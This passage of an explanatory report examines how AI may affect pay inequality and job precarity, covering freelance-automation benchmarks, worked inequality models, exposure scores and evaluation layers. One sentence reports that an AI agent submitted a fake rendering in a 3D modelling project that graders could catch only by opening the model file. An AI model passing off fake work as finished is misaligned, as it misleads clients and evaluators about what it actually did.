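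The pay gap can also narrow because experienced workers earn less. An assistant that lets a novice with two months on the job match an experienced agent could make experience less valuable, as computers did for Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks, and leave the experienced agents worse off.

In the Danish records, which come closest to a direct test, pay did not rise even for users who reported large time savings. About 85% of users spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks. If the savings were real, employers got extra work without paying more for it. Humlum and Vestergaard offer two other explanations. Workers may overestimate how much time they save, or they may accept the same pay because chatbots make the work easier or more interesting.

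### When the gains go to owners

Leigh thinks AI may well make pay more equal, but he argues that total income inequality could still rise because the largest gains may go to owners of capital. Suppose a business pays a novice 30 and an experienced worker 50, and its owner receives 120. AI then adds 50 to their total income, with 6 going to the novice and 44 to the owner. The novice's pay rises from 60% to 72% of the experienced worker's, but the owner's share of all income also rises, from 60% to about 66%.

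This argument draws partly on the task model, in which automation shifts income from labour to capital. Leigh adds a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation also raises the rate of return on wealth. Wealthy households gain most, and the higher returns compound, so the gap keeps growing.

Leigh's other concern is who owns the technology. Factories bought their own electrical machinery, and offices bought their own computers, but many businesses now rent AI from a few companies. He compares these suppliers to toll roads that the whole economy has to use. If customers can easily switch to a rival, suppliers can't charge as much and more of the gain stays with the businesses that use AI, though it may still go to their owners rather than their staff.

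Leigh also expects cheap AI to threaten countries that export services, such as India and the Philippines. Most of the customer support agents whose output became more equal worked in the Philippines for an American company. That company could one day replace them with the software.

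## How the harm can be measured, and why measurements disagree

Researchers have looked for this harm in payrolls, wage surveys, chat logs and graded emails, so their results understandably differ. They cannot observe inequality and precarity directly, so they have to measure something observable instead, a step Weidinger and colleagues call operationalisation. Every such measure leaves out part of the harm. Weidinger and colleagues recommend measuring the same harm in several ways. If the results conflict, the measures may be capturing different parts of it.

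Weidinger and colleagues sort evaluations into three layers, each taking in more context than the last. Capability evaluations test the AI system alone, human interaction evaluations study people using it, and systemic impact evaluations look at the society, economy or environment around it. Different groups can work on all three at once. The 2023 paper applies the layers in detail only to misinformation, but they also suit inequality and precarity.

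| Layer | Question for this category | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which paid work can AI do alone? | Share of real projects completed to a professional standard |
| Human interaction | Who gains from using AI, and how does the work change? | Output by skill level, pace, autonomy |
| Systemic impact | How do workers as a group fare? | Pay, hours, contract type, hiring |

### What AI can do alone

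The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a good capability test for this category because it uses real freelance work. Its 240 projects come mostly from freelancers on Upwork. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which at least two of the three think a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

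The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, as 凤凰网 reported. A second agent inspected its work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The projects include the kinds of work in the taxonomy's example. In 2025 the overall score was still close to zero, but the few successes were mostly in creative work, such as logos, advertisements and sound effects for a retro video game, so sound designers already had some reason to worry.

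Mazeika and colleagues also report results in money. In 2025, the best agent completed projects worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2% of the total, so it had succeeded mainly at cheaper jobs. Another measure, "autoflation", is how much the cost of completing all the projects falls if clients use AI wherever it does acceptable work for less. This may be the most useful measure for inequality and precarity, because a freelancer will struggle to charge $200 for something a client can get for $5.

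The index excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, so even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could do all remote work. It also gives no credit for unfinished projects. An agent that does nine-tenths of an illustration fails, although an amateur might finish the picture and charge less than a professional would.

The grading is slow because people have to do it. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, found that AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold, according to 凤凰网. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake rendering, which a judge could detect only by opening the model file.

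Capability tests can give different impressions of the same model. Fable 5.2 can complete two-fifths of a set of freelance projects. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested it and five other models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for employees.

Weidinger and colleagues regard capability tests as an early warning, because harm also depends on who uses a system and in what circumstances. If AI can do 41% of projects, freelancers might lose that work, or might use the AI to take on more clients.

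### Who gains from using AI

Trials with real users can show which workers benefit. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten such studies. In seven of them, including the customer-support study, AI narrowed the gap in output between stronger and weaker workers in the same job. In the other three, on investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating, it widened the gap.

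Benzell and Myers offer a model in which all ten results could be right. A job consists of several tasks, and workers hand a task to AI only if it does the task better than they can. The effect on inequality depends on how good the AI is and on whether the people who are best at one task are also best at the others.

Suppose a job consists of analysis and writing, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of their skills at the two tasks, as in one of the cases Benzell and Myers use. The stronger worker has a skill of 9 at both tasks, and the weaker worker has 4 at both. AI can help only with the writing.

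| AI's writing skill | Stronger worker's output | Weaker worker's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 1.5 |

At first, only the weaker worker benefits and the difference shrinks. Once the AI writes better than either of them, both use it, and the stronger worker's advantage in analysis counts for more. The difference grows again and ends up larger than it was without AI. An early trial and a later one would therefore give opposite results for the same two people. The choice of measure matters too, because the ratio between the two workers falls to 1.5 and stays there while the difference grows.

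If the stronger worker is excellent at analysis but a poor writer, AI can widen the gap from the start. Economists found that an assistant based on GPT-3 narrowed the gap between workers, but that is therefore weak evidence about the effects of much better models, even in the same job.

Weidinger and colleagues describe further limits of research at this layer. Controlled experiments isolate causes well, but the conditions may be unlike a real job, the participants are often unrepresentative, and small samples can miss small effects. Findings from user research on one product often do not apply to another. Passive monitoring, or observing how people use a system already in service, is more realistic but rarely shows what caused a change. Benzell and Myers add that many trials keep the workforce and the job fixed, which rules out dismissals and changes of role.

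The ten results also all concern output. To find out whether jobs are getting worse, a trial would need to record things like how many tasks people handle at once, how much of the day they spend checking the AI's work and whether they are free to ignore its suggestions. Weidinger and colleagues cite a study by Jia and colleagues (2023) in which AI made highly skilled employees more creative but increased negative emotions among less skilled ones. Measures of output would miss that kind of inequality. Some effects on users appear only after long or frequent use, so a short trial can miss them.

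### Forecasts, pilots and after-the-fact studies

At the systemic layer, researchers can forecast the effects of AI, study a limited release or wait and measure what happened.

Most job forecasts start from exposure scores, and the most widely used scores come from a 2023 OpenAI-led paper by Eloundou and colleagues. Lund, Euyang and colleagues explain in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) that a task counts as exposed if a tool based on a language model would at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. By this measure, 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half. But a firm that can do a task in half the time can produce twice as much or employ half as many people, and the score is the same in both cases. Weidinger and colleagues likewise warn that exposure alone does not show whether workers gain or lose.

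The accounting and inventory clerks whose jobs computers changed are a good example. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) gives the figures behind the percentages, with pay adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

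Computers left accounting clerks mainly with solving problems, and inventory clerks with counting, weighing and stocking, which take little training. Inventory clerks were better paid at first but ended up earning almost a third less per hour than accounting clerks. But if hours per worker stayed the same, total pay for inventory clerks more than doubled, while total pay for accounting clerks fell by about 5%. Which group did worse depends on whether one measures jobs, hourly pay or total pay.

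Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018, using rare, specialised words as a sign of expertise. Where automation removed expert tasks, pay fell and employment rose relative to other occupations. They acknowledge that accounting jobs may also have been lost because firms needed fewer clerks once each one got more done.

Exposure scores also depend heavily on who or what assigns them. Lund and colleagues report that Yin and colleagues had three newer AI models apply the 2023 scoring rules, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. Frank and colleagues (2025) found that exposure measures are only weakly correlated, and sometimes negatively. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions from the same employment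 data because they classify different occupations as exposed.

Pilot studies measure real effects, but those effects can disappear once the whole economy adjusts. If one design studio gives its staff AI and they produce twice as much, it can take work from its rivals and keep everyone on. If every studio does the same, clients may not want twice as many designs, and fees and jobs could fall. Weidinger and colleagues also point out that findings from one workplace may not apply to another.

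Studies done after the fact can include these adjustments. Dominski and Lee (2025), as described by Lund and colleagues, linked an exposure index to a US household survey and compared late 2022 and early 2023 with the same months two years later. An extra 10 points of exposure was associated with 0.31 fewer hours in a person's main job and a drop of 0.93 percentage points in the share of people working full time. Hours and full-time work are closer measures of precarity than the number of jobs, but they do not show what kind of contract people had.

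Dominski and Lee also link the same 10 points to a 5.6 to 8.5 percentage point fall in employment. That is hard to reconcile with the payroll data, in which employment grew even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the link with hours may partly reflect something other than AI.

Weidinger and colleagues object to after-the-fact studies mainly because the results come too late to guide a system's design or release. Early evaluations are less accurate, but developers can still act on them. By the time wage records show a clear effect, firms may already have closed their trainee schemes.

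### How a 10% fall becomes a 19% shortfall

Even researchers using the same data can report different losses. Suppose exposed occupations and comparison occupations each employ 100 people, and some years later the exposed occupations employ 90 and the comparison occupations employ 111.

- The actual fall in exposed jobs is 10 out of 100, or 10%.
- If exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, there would be 111. The shortfall is 21 out of 111, or 19%.
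- The difference between the growth rates, −10% and +11%, is 21 percentage points.

All three numbers are correct. The 19% in the American payroll study is a relative shortfall that came from a similar mix of losses in exposed jobs and growth elsewhere.

The number of missing jobs attributable to AI depends on what would have happened without it. If both groups would have grown by 11%, AI left the exposed occupations with 21 fewer jobs. If the comparison group grew only because firms spent their savings from AI there, AI removed 10 jobs from the exposed occupations and added 11 to the others. Ben Zipperer raised this second possibility about the Apollo wage study.

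Total employment in the example rises from 200 to 201, so everyone who left an exposed occupation could have found work in the other group. Whether they were harmed would then depend on the pay and security of their new jobs.

### Whether to count people who lost their jobs

Measures of inequality also depend on whom the researcher includes. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when all incomes are equal, to 1, when one person has everything. For a small group, it is the sum of the income differences between every pair of people, divided by the number of people times their total income.

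Suppose a firm employs five juniors who earn 20 each and five seniors who earn 40 each. It then introduces AI. Four juniors become more productive and their pay rises to 24, while the fifth loses their job and has no income. The seniors' pay does not change.

| Group | Sum of differences | People × total income | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 25 pairs × 20 = 500 | 10 × 300 = 3,000 | 0.167 |
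| After AI, workers only | 20 pairs × 16 = 320 | 9 × 296 = 2,664 | 0.120 |
| After AI, with the jobless junior | 320 + 296 = 616 | 10 × 296 = 2,960 | 0.208 |

The extra 296 in the last row is the sum of the gaps between the jobless junior, who has nothing, and the nine people still in work. A study of the firm's payroll would find that AI had reduced inequality by more than a quarter, while a study that followed all ten people would find that it had increased inequality by a quarter.

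Unemployment benefits also change the coefficient. If the jobless junior receives 12, and the taxes that pay for it are ignored, the coefficient is 0.165, almost the same as before AI. The same technology could therefore raise measured income inequality in a country with low benefits and leave it almost unchanged in a country with generous ones. The junior would still have lost a job, which a measure of income inequality does not fully capture.

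### How little evaluation there was

When the taxonomy came out, few evaluations of generative AI measured its systemic impact. Of the evaluations that Weidinger and colleagues found up to October 2023, 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. They named socioeconomic and environmental harms as one of the areas with the largest gaps.

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, extended the review to more than 200 evaluations published by mid-December 2023. Representation and toxicity accounted for 95 of them. Socioeconomic and environmental harms were still among the least covered, although systemic evaluations were more common there than for most other risks. Rauh and colleagues attributed the general shortage of systemic evaluations partly to AI practitioners' preference for automated benchmarks, which are familiar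 to them. They recommended borrowing established methods from the social sciences, such as economic impact assessments and long-term studies of workers.

Economists have since done much of this for jobs and pay, but much less for pace, autonomy and security of contract.

### Who should measure the harm, and who decides how much is acceptable

Weidinger and colleagues assign each layer to whoever is best placed to evaluate it, though they want all parties to share some responsibility. Companies that develop AI models should test capabilities. Companies that build products with the models should study how people use those products. Governments, civic groups and other outside organisations should take the lead on systemic impact, because they have specialist knowledge and access to public data, and because governments are responsible for long-term public safety.

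The division is less clear for this category. Both the payroll study and the Apollo study relied on Anthropic's data about how people use Claude, so outside researchers partly depend on an AI company to measure the harm. Employers also hold many of the records on pay, hours and pace of work.

Independence also matters, because developers who know a test can train their systems to pass it. Weidinger and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some evaluations secret from developers. The Remote Labor Index partly does this by keeping 230 of its 240 projects private.

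Weidinger et al. do not say how much inequality or precarity is acceptable. In their view, a threshold is legitimate only if it comes from a suitable process, such as an expert group, a democratic institution or a fair public deliberation that centres on the people affected. For this harm, those people would include illustrators, call-centre staff, and young people who have not yet been hired and so appear in no firm's records.
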